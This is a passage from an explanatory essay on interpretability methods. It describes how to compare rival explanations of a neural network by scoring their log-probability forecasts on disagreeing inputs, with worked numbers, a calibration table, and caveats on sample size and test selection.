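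Correct forecasts are enough for someone who only needs to predict the model's outputs, as long as the forecasts cover difficult changes to the inputs. Someone who wants to edit the model also needs correct forecasts of what the edits will do, and for those it matters whether the explanation names the real causes. If two explanations agree about every input and every possible intervention, no experiment on the model can distinguish them. But nobody can run all those experiments, and an explanation that names the right causes gives some reason to trust it in untested cases.

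### Scoring the disagreements

Both kinds of forecast can be scored in the same way:

1. Turn each explanation into a rule that gives a probability for every possible answer on any input in an agreed range.
2. Search that range for inputs where the rules favour different answers, and choose the test inputs from these at random.
3. Write down the probabilities from both rules, and from a baseline without an explanation, before running the model.
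4. Run the model, and for each rule add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the model's actual answers.

The IOI prompts in which both names occur twice are a natural test of this kind. The rules "remove every repeated name" and "remove the giver's name" give the same answer on ordinary prompts, but only the second fits GPT-2 small's usual answer when both names are repeated.

Suppose two explanations disagree on 20 yes-or-no inputs, and each gives its answer a probability of 90%. The first is right on 14 and the second on 6. On each input, the correct explanation's log-likelihood is higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 nats. The first explanation is right eight more times, so its total is higher by 8 × 2.2, or about 17.6 nats. This calculation doesn't use loss recovered, so the gap would be the same if the first explanation had recovered 80% of the loss and the second 99%.

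A gap of 17.6 nats means that the first rule gave the observed answers about 43 million times as much probability as the second. That sounds conclusive, but a comparison with other forecasters gives a different impression:

| Forecaster | Total log-probability (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| First explanation, 90% confident | −15.3 |
| Second explanation, 90% confident | −32.9 |
| Gives every answer 50% | −13.9 |
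| First explanation, 70% confident | −12.2 |

The winner does worse than a coin flip because it was far too confident. A rule with 90% accuracy would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about 1% of the time. Lowering the first explanation's confidence to 70% makes it score better than the coin flip, but only by 1.6 nats. Anyone who makes this adjustment after seeing the results should check it on new inputs.

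Twenty inputs is also a small sample. If the two explanations were equally likely to be right on each disagreement, a split of 14 to 6 or wider, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time. With 60 inputs, a split of 42 to 18 or wider would occur about 0.3% of the time.

Inputs on which both explanations give the same probabilities add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the gap. But they can make the gap look small in ordinary accuracy. If the 20 disagreements are part of a test of 1,000 inputs, and both explanations are right on 950 of the other 980, their accuracies are 96.4% and 95.6%, which most people would call a tie.

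If the explanations agree on every input, the test can use interventions instead, treating the value that each intervention sets as part of the input. Each explanation then gives a probability for the output after the intervention, and the scoring stays the same.

### Fair inputs and vague explanations

The choice of test cases can decide which explanation wins. In the network with two copying nodes, if A is switched off while X is 1, {B} predicts correctly and {A} doesn't. Switching B off instead gives the opposite result. A supporter of either circuit could therefore choose a test that favours it, although both circuits are incomplete. To prevent this, the two sides can agree on a range of cases beforehand and draw the tests from it at random. Alternatively, each side can propose half of the cases.

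Even a fair selection of the inputs on which explanations disagree may consist mostly of strange ones. If two explanations of a translation model disagree on one sentence in 10,000, the one that predicts those sentences better may be no better for ordinary use. The difference could still matter a lot to a safety researcher looking for a rare failure. Reporting how often the explanations disagree, alongside the score, lets readers judge whether the difference matters for their purpose. Finding disagreements also takes work, especially when the explanations agree almost everywhere.

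Some explanations are too vague to test directly. For example, "this head tracks sentiment" doesn't give a probability for the model's next word. Someone has to fill in the missing steps, so the score partly measures that person's knowledge of language models. Using several people or a fixed program makes this step more consistent. Comparing the results with predictions made without the explanation shows how much of the success comes from background knowledge.

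Logarithmic scoring can also favour an explanation that makes no definite predictions. In the 20-input example, a rule that always answers 50% scores better than the more informative explanation does at 90% confidence. A vague explanation should therefore not be preferred just because the other was stated with too much confidence. If neither explanation beats the baseline, the test gives no reason to rely on either for forecasting.
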